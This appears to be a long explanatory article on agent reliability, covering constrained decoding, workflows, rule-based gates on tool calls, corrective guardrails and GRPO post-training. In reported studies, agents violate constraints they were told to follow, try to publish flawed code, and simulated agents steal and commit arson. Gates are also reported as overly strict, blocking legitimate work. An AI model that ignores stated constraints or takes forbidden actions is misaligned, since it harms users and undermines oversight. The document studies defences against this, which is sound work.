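Financial analysis can be divided among agents, with one reading the news about a merger while another goes through company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. A single agent has to do this research in sequence and tends to cover less. But crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps, each of which depends on the one before: look up the recipe, move the blocks into place, and craft the wall. Teams of agents assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check an inventory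 that everyone could already see. They used their budget on messages about work that one agent could have done directly.

The average change in performance across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%. Extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks each. The newest models tested were of the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation, and current models may coordinate better. They also succeed more often when working alone, which leaves a team less room to improve on tasks like these.

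Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures create, based on token counts in the records of each run. The share of failed tasks rose much less, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

A 2025 analysis by Cemri and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), also found that multi-agent systems often had minimal gains over single agents. It covered seven frameworks and more than 200 tasks, and identified 14 ways in which the teams failed, including vague roles, information not reaching the agent that needed it, and stopping too early. Rewording prompts was not enough to fix these problems.

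Some reported gains may be noise. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two ways of sharing information between agents on τ²-bench retail tasks and detected no improvement from either. It had only 8 to 17 informative pairs of runs, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Differences between equivalent configurations in the same project ranged from −3 to +18 percentage points, so a ten-point gain in a single comparison may be due to chance.

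These studies mostly concern agents that share one task. Handing a conversation to an agent that specializes in refunds is less risky, because only one agent works at a time and it receives the whole history. The handoff in effect changes the instructions and tools partway through a single run.

### How constrained decoding works

Orchestration fixes the order of the steps. Constrained decoding controls the text within a step by blocking, as the model generates, every token that would break a required format. The format usually comes from a schema, a description of which fields the output must contain and what type of value each can hold. The process has four steps:

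1. Before generation, software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted output.
2. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue the text towards a permitted output. It masks all the others, setting their probabilities to zero.
3. It renormalizes the remaining probabilities, which means scaling them up so that they add up to 1.
4. The decoder samples a token from these probabilities, and the software returns to step 2 until the output is complete.

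If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v \mid x)$ after the text $x$, and $A(x)$ is the set of allowed tokens, masking produces

$$q(v \mid x) = \frac{p(v \mid x)}{\sum_{u \in A(x)} p(u \mid x)} \quad \text{for } v \in A(x)$$

and zero for every other token. Suppose the schema requires order numbers to consist of "#W" and seven digits. After "#W289044", the model can only produce one more digit, however strongly it would prefer to write "unknown".

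Constrained decoding largely solves wrong formatting, but the guarantee applies only to completed outputs, so a response that reaches its length limit can still break off in the middle of a field. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt. Without constraints, four models followed the schema in 79% to 93% of tasks and the fifth in all of them. With constraints, all five followed it every time.

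The extra computing time depends on the software. XGrammar, one of the two tools that Chavan tested, compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines, the other tool, took 2 to 5 seconds on average to compile a schema and 19.5 seconds in the worst case. It also slowed generation by 9% to 13% for four of the five models. A company that reuses the same few schemas can compile them once, so slow compilation matters mainly when schemas change between requests.

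The same method could enforce much more than field names and types. An article republished by O'Reilly gives the example of limiting a model to legal chess moves. Developers who run open-weight models can already use such constraints, but according to the article, most commercial interfaces offer constrained decoding only for JSON, a standard text format for structured data.

### How masking distorts the choice

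Masking prevents invalid outputs, but it can also change which valid output the model produces. Suppose the schema for a return form allows only two reasons, "not received" and "wrong item", and a customer complains that a chair looks nothing like its photo. Without masking, the model would most likely write "not as described", which the schema does not allow. Suppose also that the model's first token is "not" with a probability of 0.8 and "wrong" with a probability of 0.2. Without masking, it would follow "not" with "received" only 5% of the time, and "wrong" with "item" 90% of the time.

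Both first tokens pass the mask because each can begin an allowed value, so the model chooses "not" 80% of the time. The mask then blocks "as", leaving only "received". As a result, 80% of runs record that the customer never received the chair, even though they have it at home.

An alternative is to let the model write freely, throw away every invalid output and look at what remains. This gives the model's own probabilities conditioned on validity:

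$$P(\text{not} \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.04}{0.22} \approx 18\%$$

| Recorded reason | No mask | Step-by-step masking | Conditioned on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not received" | 4% | 80% | 18% |
| "wrong item" | 18% | 20% | 82% |
| Invalid output | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Masking differs from conditioning because it considers only whether a valid ending exists and ignores how likely the model is to produce one. An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance of a valid ending after it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes this as

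$$p(v \mid x, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid x) \cdot \frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

where $h$ is the probability that the model, continuing freely from a given text, ends with a valid output. For "not" in the example, this is $0.8 \times 0.05 / 0.22$, the same 18%. But calculating $h$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, which is impractical for real outputs. Generating freely and discarding failures gives the right distribution too, but in this case it would take four or five attempts on average, and far more with a demanding schema.

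In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) approximate the correction instead. They collect 1,000 free outputs for each grammar, record which ones are valid, and train a small model to use the current position in the grammar and the next token to estimate the chance of a valid ending. In tests on logical formulas and database queries, this brought the results on average four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while a method based on repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long.

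*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to contradict this. It proves that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer as long as the schema allows that answer and the prompt, the expected format and the preceding reasoning stay the same. At each step, masking divides the probability of the correct token by the total probability of the allowed tokens. That total is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer either stays the same or rises.

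Both results can be true because Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with no masking, whereas Özgü and colleagues compare it with conditioning. In the table, if "wrong item" were the correct reason, masking would raise its probability from 18% to 20%, as the proof requires, but conditioning would raise it to 82%.

The proof also counts an invalid output as a wrong answer like any other. For an agent, an invalid output is often better than a valid but wrong one, because the harness detects it and can retry or ask a person. In the example, masking turns most detectable failures into a false statement that raises no error. Conditioning would not really solve this problem either, since a chair that looks different from its photo isn't necessarily the wrong item. The schema needs another option, such as "other" with room for an explanation.

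### Whether a required format makes answers worse

Many developers suspect that forcing a model to answer in JSON makes it reason less well. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding. Six open-weight models answered questions in mathematics, science and logic, first without a required format, then in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Average accuracy was 61.5% without a format. Asking for one lowered it to 57.3%, and adding constrained decoding lowered it to 55.7%, so most of the loss came from the request in the prompt. Constrained decoding raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 56% to 92%, so models lost accuracy whether or not they followed the format.

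Lee and colleagues link the loss in accuracy to changes in output length. Outputs in a required format were usually shorter than free answers, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format made the output much shorter or longer. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second call recovered most of the loss. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2, but it required twice as many calls. Letting the model think privately before giving a formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11.

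Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or no accuracy when asked for a specific format, and sometimes did better. But when Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 nano to follow an XML grammar, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 percentage points, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. It didn't have this problem with JSON, probably because its training had concentrated on that format. Developers who need an unusual format should therefore test it with the exact model they plan to use.

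Nguyen and colleagues also attribute the difference between JSON and free reasoning mainly to the prompt. In their tests of open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, masked output was as good as or better than unmasked output when the prompt and format were the same. The most consistent gains came from adding known facts about the answer to the schema. For a task that asks for the last letters of four names, they allowed only answers of exactly four letters. Such constraints improved results by up to 17.4%. Fixing the start of the model's reasoning was less dependable. Making every answer begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped in mathematics, but it lowered one small model's score by 6.6% on a set of competition problems.

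For agents, the practical advice is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the tool call that follows. A rigid schema is most likely to interfere in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, because handling the format can take up a considerable part of their capacity (*The Constraint Tax*, 2026).

### False values in a valid format

A grammar defines which strings are permitted but contains no information about what the customer ordered or said, so a call that returns the wrong item is still valid. Code can narrow the choice by building the schema from the customer's order, so that it permits only the item numbers in that order. The model then can't invent a number, but it can still choose the wrong one.

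*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether output that follows a schema also contains the correct values. It gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, then compared every value in the output with the correct one. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97% of the text tasks, but only 49% of its outputs were correct in every field. GLM-4.7 had the highest share of correct individual values, at 83%. With transcripts of meetings, no model got more than 24% of values right. In one of those meetings, participants described a target market aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded it as 25 to 35.

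These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The scoring required exact matches, so "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American", and correct items in a different order also lost points. Singh and colleagues switched off reasoning wherever they could, and they work for a company whose own extraction model appears in the ranking. Stronger models have also come out since. But the large difference between format and content appeared in every model, and enforcing the schema did little to reduce it. In a separate test of three models on the meeting transcripts, enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

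Enforcing a schema corrects values that are wrong only in their type. Two of the models in Chavan's tests wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number, and constrained decoding fixed every case. It did not fix a missing tool call. One task called for a web search followed by an email, but the smallest model requested only the search, and the output was valid because the schema required at least one tool call. Requiring two calls would not necessarily have helped. Another small model requested both, but the body of its email contained only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan's scoring gave this full marks because all the required fields were present.

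### When a request doesn't fit the workflow

The usual objection to fixed workflows is that customers ask for things their designers did not foresee. The state machine above would fail the customer with the water bottle, who wanted to compare a return with an exchange. Interpret can output only one of the two actions, and Quote calculates only one sum. An agent in an open loop can look up both. Mui acknowledges the problem, writing that rigid rule trees "shatter" when a customer phrases something in a way the tree does not cover.

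Lim and colleagues found evidence for the objection when they compared their state machine with an agent that read descriptions of procedures and an agent that had no such support. The state machine lowered the success rate of four of the five models. A company might accept that if the machine reliably prevented a worse error, but agents could bypass its verification step.

The objection also applies to maintenance. A workflow that works around one model's weaknesses may hold back its successor, and someone has to notice this and rebuild it. Lim and colleagues found that both the state machine and the written procedures did better relative to the unsupported agent when the agent had poor information about its situation. They conclude that orchestration makes up for missing information and adds little when the agent already has that information. If so, giving the agent better information may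 be a better use of effort than adding states.

Defenders of workflows reply that a company doesn't have to fix every step. It could keep Identify, Confirm and Execute in code, let the model handle the conversation between them freely, and transfer the customer to a person when the fixed steps don't fit the request. The customer with the water bottle would then get both sums and still have to press the button. Salesforce's guide recommends this mixture, but suggests free reasoning for open-ended customer support and for new products whose procedures are still changing. Other work already comes in fixed stages. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) gives the example of translating old business software, where each stage depends on known tools and produces a result that software can check. Letting a model decide the order of these stages makes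 runs vary, and earlier research left it unclear whether doing so brings any benefit.

Rebuilding a workflow also takes less work if a model writes it. In *AgentOrch* (2026), a model reads a company's written procedure and writes the complete workflow before any case arrives. Software then runs that workflow on each case without calling the model again. An agent that decides step by step needs on average 23 times as many model calls per procedure. When the workflow fails on some cases, the model can revise it using the records of those runs, so a change of procedure or model doesn't have to require months of reprogramming.

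How long a fixed step remains useful depends on why it was added. If developers split requests into small pieces because a model misses parts of long ones, they can remove that step once a newer model handles whole requests reliably. A step that requires customers to confirm a refund enforces company policy, so it stays whichever model the company uses.

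## Checking each action before it takes effect

A company can also leave the order of the steps to the agent and check only each action the agent proposes. It can do this with a gate, which is code between the model and the tools that accepts or rejects each tool call before anything changes.

The main argument for gates is that a rule in code holds however the model reasons. In one airline task from τ²-bench, a customer gives a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that agents without a gate got this task right in at most 1 of 16 runs. With a gate they got it right in all 16, because the gate takes its facts from the booking database rather than from the conversation. A rule in a gate also can't be lost when the harness summarizes a long session, because it doesn't depend on the context.

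Refusing an action beforehand may also work better than penalizing it afterwards. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of Grok agents that could steal from each other and set fire to buildings. When software refused every such action in advance, it blocked 341 attempts over 18 runs and no crimes took place. The absence of crime follows almost by definition, and two of the three authors designed the protocol they were testing. The more informative result is that after an agent was penalized, the median time until its next crime was one hour of game time.

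### One gate, step by step

Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function:

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

The airline's policy allows a cancellation if the ticket is business class, the customer booked within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or insurance covers the customer's reason. Nobody can cancel a trip after flying part of it. A simple gate for this policy might look like this:

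```
def cancellation_gate(tool_name, args, db):
    if tool_name != "cancel_reservation":
        return allow()
    r = db.reservations[args["reservation_id"]]
    if r.any_flight_departed:
        return reject("Part of this trip has already been flown.")
    if (r.cabin == "business" or r.hours_since_booking <= 24
            or r.airline_cancelled or r.insured):
        return allow()
    return reject("This booking does not qualify for cancellation.")
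```

Suppose a customer wants to cancel an uninsured economy booking made by accident three days ago. The agent generates the cancellation call, and the harness passes it to the gate before running it. The gate finds that the booking meets none of the conditions. The harness then skips the cancellation function, leaving the booking unchanged, and puts the rejection message in the context where the function's result would have been. The model continues from there and can explain the policy or suggest a change of flight.

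This gate allows more than the policy does. Insurance covers only certain reasons, such as illness, but the database doesn't contain the customer's reason, so the gate lets every insured booking through. A rejection also doesn't ensure that the agent finds a permitted solution. In one airline task, the agent kept repeating calls the gate rejected and failed all five runs.

The gate itself can also fail. If the reservation number doesn't exist, the lookup raises an error before the gate reaches a decision. Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, meaning the harness logs the error and runs the call anyway, so a bug in a gate can't block legitimate work. A gate that fails closed rejects the call instead. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, use this rule:

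$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c)\ \land\ \bigwedge_{r} r(c)\ \land\ \bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c)\ \land\ \text{ErrorFree}(c)$$

Here $c$ is the proposed call together with the relevant facts and history. At least one permit $p$ must apply, every requirement $r$ must hold, no prohibition $f$ may apply, and every check must run without error. The last condition matters because missing data can cause a forbidden call to be allowed. For example, if a rule forbids cancellation once a flight has departed and the departure record is missing, code that treats the missing record as "not departed" will allow the call.

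Failing closed makes sense for refunds and deletions, where a delay usually does less harm than a mistake. Failing open is easier to justify for actions that the company can reverse.

### Three ways to write the rules

A gate written in ordinary code is easy to understand, but a large company may need hundreds of rules, so several groups have designed languages for writing them.

In *AgentSpec*, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, every rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new colleague might have the same name:

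```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

One rule makes the software pause and ask the user before the agent makes a transfer to anyone other than a verified family member. A rule can also stop the run, make the model re-examine its plan, or substitute an action the developer chose in advance. With rules like these, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in the test, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged 333 programs, 58 of which Wang and colleagues judged harmless on inspection. They wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would handle unexpected risks.

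A model can write such rules too. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 draft rules for the household robot from examples, then tested them on scenarios o1 had not seen. About 96% of the plans that the rules stopped were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. The user is responsible for reviewing and approving generated rules.

Some requirements depend on what led to an action. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a system called FORGE that records every message, tool call and result in a graph. Edges connect each event to the later events that may depend on it. The rules are in Datalog, a query language that can follow a chain of edges of any length. One rule for a coding agent forbids publishing code before a security scan:

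```
Deny(a) :- IsPush(a), UncoveredBySast(_).
```

FORGE blocks an agent from publishing code if any recent edit has no passing scan after it. In a demonstration, a user asks VS Code's Copilot agent for a search feature. The agent pastes the search text straight into a database query, which would let visitors run their own database commands. The unit tests don't cover this flaw, so they pass, and the agent tries to publish. FORGE blocks the call and reports which scan is missing. The agent runs the scan, which detects the flaw. It then rewrites the query and publishes the code after the required scans pass. Running the scan before editing wouldn't have worked, because FORGE's graph records which edits each scan covers.

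The same technique can trace where information came from. An email to an outside address may be fine if it draws only on a public document, but a Datalog rule can block it if it draws, even indirectly, on a confidential file.

FORGE accepts rules that a model has translated from a written policy. Palumbo and colleagues propose checking the translation for coverage, which means that every requirement in the policy has at least one rule, and for faithfulness, which means that every rule has a basis in the policy. Software can also search the finished rules for contradictions and redundancies.

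*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) automates more of this process. Gemini 3 Pro reads the system prompt, tool descriptions and company policy documents, then drafts rules in Cedar, an authorization language from Amazon. A "hard critic" uses ordinary software to check the draft for syntax errors, fields that don't exist, contradictions and rules with no effect. A "soft critic" uses further model calls to compare the rules with the meaning of the original text. Gemini revises the draft using feedback from both. Cedar doesn't keep a record of earlier actions by itself, so it is less suited than Datalog to rules about the order of steps.

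Mondl and colleagues tested automatic translation on an 88-rule policy for agents that use medical records. The policy comes from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), where people had written enforcement code for 23 of the rules by hand. The automatic translation covered more of the policy, though a model's judgement that a translated rule matches its source can be wrong.

### What goes wrong in translation

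*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that uses a model to turn policies into gates, and mistakes were common in the first draft. One policy told the agent to authenticate the customer before any action. The model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past it. Another draft rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even check a flight's status.

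Yu and colleagues catch these errors with simple checks against the tool descriptions, such as whether a rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% for the shop. A larger model made fewer such errors but did not eliminate them. With the corrected rules, the share of an agent's database changes that broke the encoded airline policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Far fewer changes went through (116 instead of 353), but the agent's success rate did not fall.

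Sankar and colleagues went further and proved that their gate's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules. They wrote the rules and the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On τ²-bench, agents without the gate carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and agents with it carried out none. But a model judge still found violations of the written policy in 5.6% of runs with the gate and 9.7% without it. The judge makes mistakes, and the formal rules cover only the parts of the policy that a tool-call check can enforce. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the policy, and it doesn't guarantee that people formalized the rules correctly.

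A rule can also be correct but weaker than its author intended. FORGE's airline rules require the customer's confirmation before a change, but accept any earlier "yes" in the conversation, even one about another booking. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to one exact proposal and let the agent use that confirmation only once.

### Four gates for an airline agent

Reddy and colleagues measured the effect of gates on ordinary customer service in the most detail. They ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, five times on each of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. The airline's tools do not enforce its written policy, so 78% of the failures were silent.

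They then added four gates, which check that a booking qualifies for cancellation, that baggage charges are right, that the number of passengers stays the same, and that the agent has read a record before changing it. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a repeat with 15 new runs per task, it rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Consistency improved even more in relative terms, with pass^5 rising from 8% to 26%.

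Blocking calls helps an agent complete tasks because a single forbidden change to the database is enough to fail a task. When the correct outcome is to leave a booking alone, blocking the cancellation is most of what the task requires. The results fit this explanation. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

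The gates differed enormously in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the correct solution to the task, and included a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, that they had left out of the main experiment:

| Gate | Calls rejected | Rightly | Wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
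| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |

The cancellation gate made half of all the rejections, none of them wrong. Removing it from the set of five gates lowered the success rate by 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. Reddy and colleagues conclude that this gate produced almost all of the 12-point gain. That is probably right, although the 2-point drop doesn't show how much of the gain came from this gate.

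Deterministic code can be wrong, and it repeats its errors under the same conditions. The baggage gate, for example, blocked 40 legitimate calls for every 2 it should have blocked.

With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the same four gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they made results worse on three tasks. This is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from a single experiment with five runs per task and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Palumbo and colleagues' results offer some independent support. With FORGE's much larger set of airline rules, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.5% to 86.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, and its pass^4 fell from 76% to 68%.

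Gates add little where the tools already refuse forbidden calls. On eight retail tasks, where the shop's own functions check many of the conditions, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 with Reddy and colleagues' gates, mostly because of a bug in one gate. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of whether models call functions correctly, a gate that checked whether each function exists rejected nothing in 200 tasks. Palumbo and colleagues found only a small average gain in retail, from 86.3% to 87.4%. A company that controls its tools can put the rule in the function itself instead of adding a separate gate.

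The experiment also leaves some questions open. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks. They did not try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt. Some of the gain may come from the rejection message, which includes what the agent did wrong.

Sankar and colleagues tested the effect of the gate's message separately, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a gate, 68.9% with a gate that reported only that a call had not run, and 70.9% with one that also named the broken rule and gave a hint. Explaining the refusal therefore seems to help a little. The gate did not raise overall success, possibly because agents without it made few forbidden changes.

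### A robot that knows the rule and breaks it

*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compares stating a constraint only in the prompt with enforcing it through tools outside the model. A language model agent wrote the program that controlled a simulated robot arm. Each of the 32 tasks included an obstacle that the prompt told the agent not to touch. In one task, the arm had to put a carton of orange juice in a basket without hitting a wine bottle. The agent mentioned the bottle in its reasoning but then planned a straight path through it.

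In the enforced version, the model has to propose a route before the arm moves. Software outside the model rejects any route on which the gripper, or the object it is holding, passes within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The model then plans another. A further check chooses the direction from which the gripper approaches if the obstacle stands next to the target. Every setting in the table below covers 320 attempts and includes the warning in the prompt:

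| | Task completed | Obstacle not moved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prompt only | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5, with checks | 79% | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompt only | 50% | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with checks | 81% | 92% | 78% |

The newer model hit the obstacle more often than the older one when it had only the prompt. Xu and colleagues trace many of the collisions to a library of stored skills recorded in earlier runs, in scenes without obstacles. When a stored movement fitted the task, the agent replayed it and ignored the constraint. Without the library and the other tools, GPT-6 Astra avoided hitting the obstacle in 62.5% of attempts, partly because it often failed before getting near it.

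The checks come with tools that locate the objects, draw routes between them and choose how to grip, so the comparison reflects these added abilities as well as the difference between asking and enforcing. The large rise in completed tasks suggests that the abilities matter a good deal. Some collisions still happen because the checks rely on approximate measurements of the scene, whereas a gate on a booking database can use exact records. In 40 trials per setting on a real robot arm, the checks raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 27.5% to 65% and its rate of avoiding obstacles from 45% to 82.5%.

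### Correcting an action instead of refusing it

Refusing to cancel a booking is safe because the booking stays as it was. Refusal doesn't work for a car approaching an obstacle, and in office work it can leave a customer without help. Many guardrails therefore try to steer the agent to a permitted action.

When a guardrail rejects a call, the simplest response is to return the reason and let the model try again. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that do this up to a fixed number of times, then block the call permanently and send a person the full history. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent can give up the action or propose a revised call, which goes through the guardrail again.

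Software can also supply the new action. When a requested amount or other argument breaks a rule, Sankar and colleagues' system searches for a similar call and proves that the rules allow it. If an account has 40 units left and the agent tries to spend 70, the system can propose 40. It has so far been tested only on recorded runs, where it found an alternative for 88 of 252 such rejections, typically in 2 milliseconds. The developer has to specify which edits preserve the user's intention, because spending 40 instead of 70 may be fine for an advertising budget but would underpay an invoice.

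Some errors become visible only several steps later. Suppose a shopping agent has to bring an overfull cart below $50 and can remove only five items. Removing a cheap item looks harmless, since it lowers the total, but it may make the target unreachable. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, borrow a method from control engineering for such cases. They define a margin $\ell$, such as the budget minus the cart total or a car's distance from the nearest obstacle, which is negative after a failure. The value of a situation $z_0$ is the best worst-case margin that any course of action $\pi$ can achieve from there:

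$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that learns to estimate this value for each proposed action. It lets an action through if the estimate is positive, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest estimate.

ReGuard got a car safely to its goal in 77% of simulated driving runs when it chose every action, while the best of five general-purpose models managed 40%. Pandya and colleagues also used it to guard other models and compared it with a monitor that only stops the agent when it predicts a collision. The monitor allowed the fewest crashes because it ended the run, but no more cars reached their goal than without it. Adding a recovery method did not help much either, because the monitor looked only one step ahead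 and warned too late.

The evidence outside driving is thin. In the shopping test, ReGuard met the budget for seven of eight carts, and so did GPT-4o without a guardrail. ReGuard is also a learned model, so it doesn't provide the certainty of a rule in code. It identified only 56% of the driving actions that led to failure. It needs a simulator to learn from and a definition of failure that doesn't change. A company could create both more easily for a shopping cart than for a conversation with an upset customer.

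### When rules block useful work

The practical objection to gates is that people switch them off. Mondl and colleagues report from field tests that policy authors tend to write overly strict rules to reduce risk, and that developers disable the protection entirely when the rules interfere with the agent's work.

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the medical-records agent through the Cedar rules, and in one setting the rules stopped all 89 runs that tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. The experiment measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, but not whether the agent could still do its job. A hospital that installed these rules without changing the agent could probably use it only to look things up.

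Broad restrictions can reduce task completion in other settings too. When Sankar and colleagues limited agents to reading data, the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell from 53% to 12.5%. With no attacker present, GPT-4o succeeded at 84% of a set of banking, travel and office tasks. Its success rate fell to 62.5% under Palumbo and colleagues' rules about the origin of information, and to 33% under a stricter policy that blocks consequential actions after any contact with untrusted content.

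By contrast, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* concludes that rules in code can remove a large class of violations without making agents less useful. The airline results support this for rules that match the company's existing policy, since blocking a cancellation that was never allowed doesn't interfere with the agent's legitimate work. Rules make agents less useful mostly when they forbid a whole category of actions because some of them might be harmful, or when they contain mistakes. The checks add little time. FORGE usually decides in less than a millisecond, and airline runs with it took about 5% longer on average, partly because agents had to recover from rejections.

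Developers can find many of the bad rules before customers do. Yu and colleagues test new rules on recordings of the agent working without them, looking for rules that would have blocked calls in successful runs. In one test, a check would have refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in successful runs but none of another's, so developers could remove it from the first tool and keep it on the second without switching off the gate. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses records of harmless tasks to find excessive restrictions, and it uses a solver to search for cases in which the rules would allow something they shouldn't.

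## Training reliability into the model

A gate stops only the calls that its rules describe. The simple cancellation gate above, for example, could not check why insured customers wanted to cancel. An agent with a habit of checking such things would have asked. The main argument for internal control is that a trained tendency can carry over to cases that the rule writers did not foresee.

The experiments on summarized sessions offer some support. Losing a rule from the context did much less damage when the rule forbade something that models tend to refuse anyway. That reluctance presumably comes from the developers' training, so the agent kept it after losing the rule.

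### Governance inside the agent's reasoning

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument by comparing agents with employees. An employee who understands the purpose of a policy can apply it to a situation the policy doesn't mention. In the paper's design, the agent pauses before every consequential action, goes through the applicable rules and reasons about whether they permit it. The agent then proceeds, revises the action or passes the decision to a person.

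Bandara and colleagues tested putting rules inside the agent's reasoning on a supermarket supply-chain workflow. They ran four scenarios ten times each, and the agents decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs. They conclude that this approach produces more consistent compliance than external enforcement, but their experiment can't show this because it didn't include an external gate for comparison. In one scenario, the order was for $45,000 and a rule required human approval above $10,000. The agents got this right in nine of ten runs, while a gate that compared the two numbers would have got it right every time.

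The evidence that agents can handle unforeseen cases is also thin. In one example, an agent was about to contact a supplier missing from the company's registry, noticed the problem and chose a registered supplier instead. But one of its rules already covered this case, because it required the agent to contact only registered suppliers.

Bandara and colleagues did not train a model either. Their harness relies on careful prompting, inserting the rules into the system prompt before each model call. They acknowledge that the agent has no lasting memory of the rules, and recommend adding a deterministic layer where a company needs certainty. Evidence for internal control has to come from experiments that change the model's weights.

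### How GRPO changes a model

Post-training means further training of an existing model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good runs and adjust the weights to make each token in those runs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own runs and software scores them. Reinforcement learning suits agents because checking the final state of a database is often easier than writing out a perfect run.

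GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that the prompt optimizer GEPA competed against, is short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times.
2. Software gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The method compares each reward with the group's average $\bar r$ and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$. The result is the attempt's advantage:

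$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

4. It adjusts the weights so that tokens from attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens from attempts with a negative advantage become less probable. Many versions add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
5. The process repeats with new tasks.

Suppose an agent attempts the water-bottle return four times. It returns the bottle in three attempts, earning a reward of 1 each time, and returns the office chair in the fourth, earning 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and the failed one has −1.73. After the update, the agent is less likely to put the chair's item number in that call.

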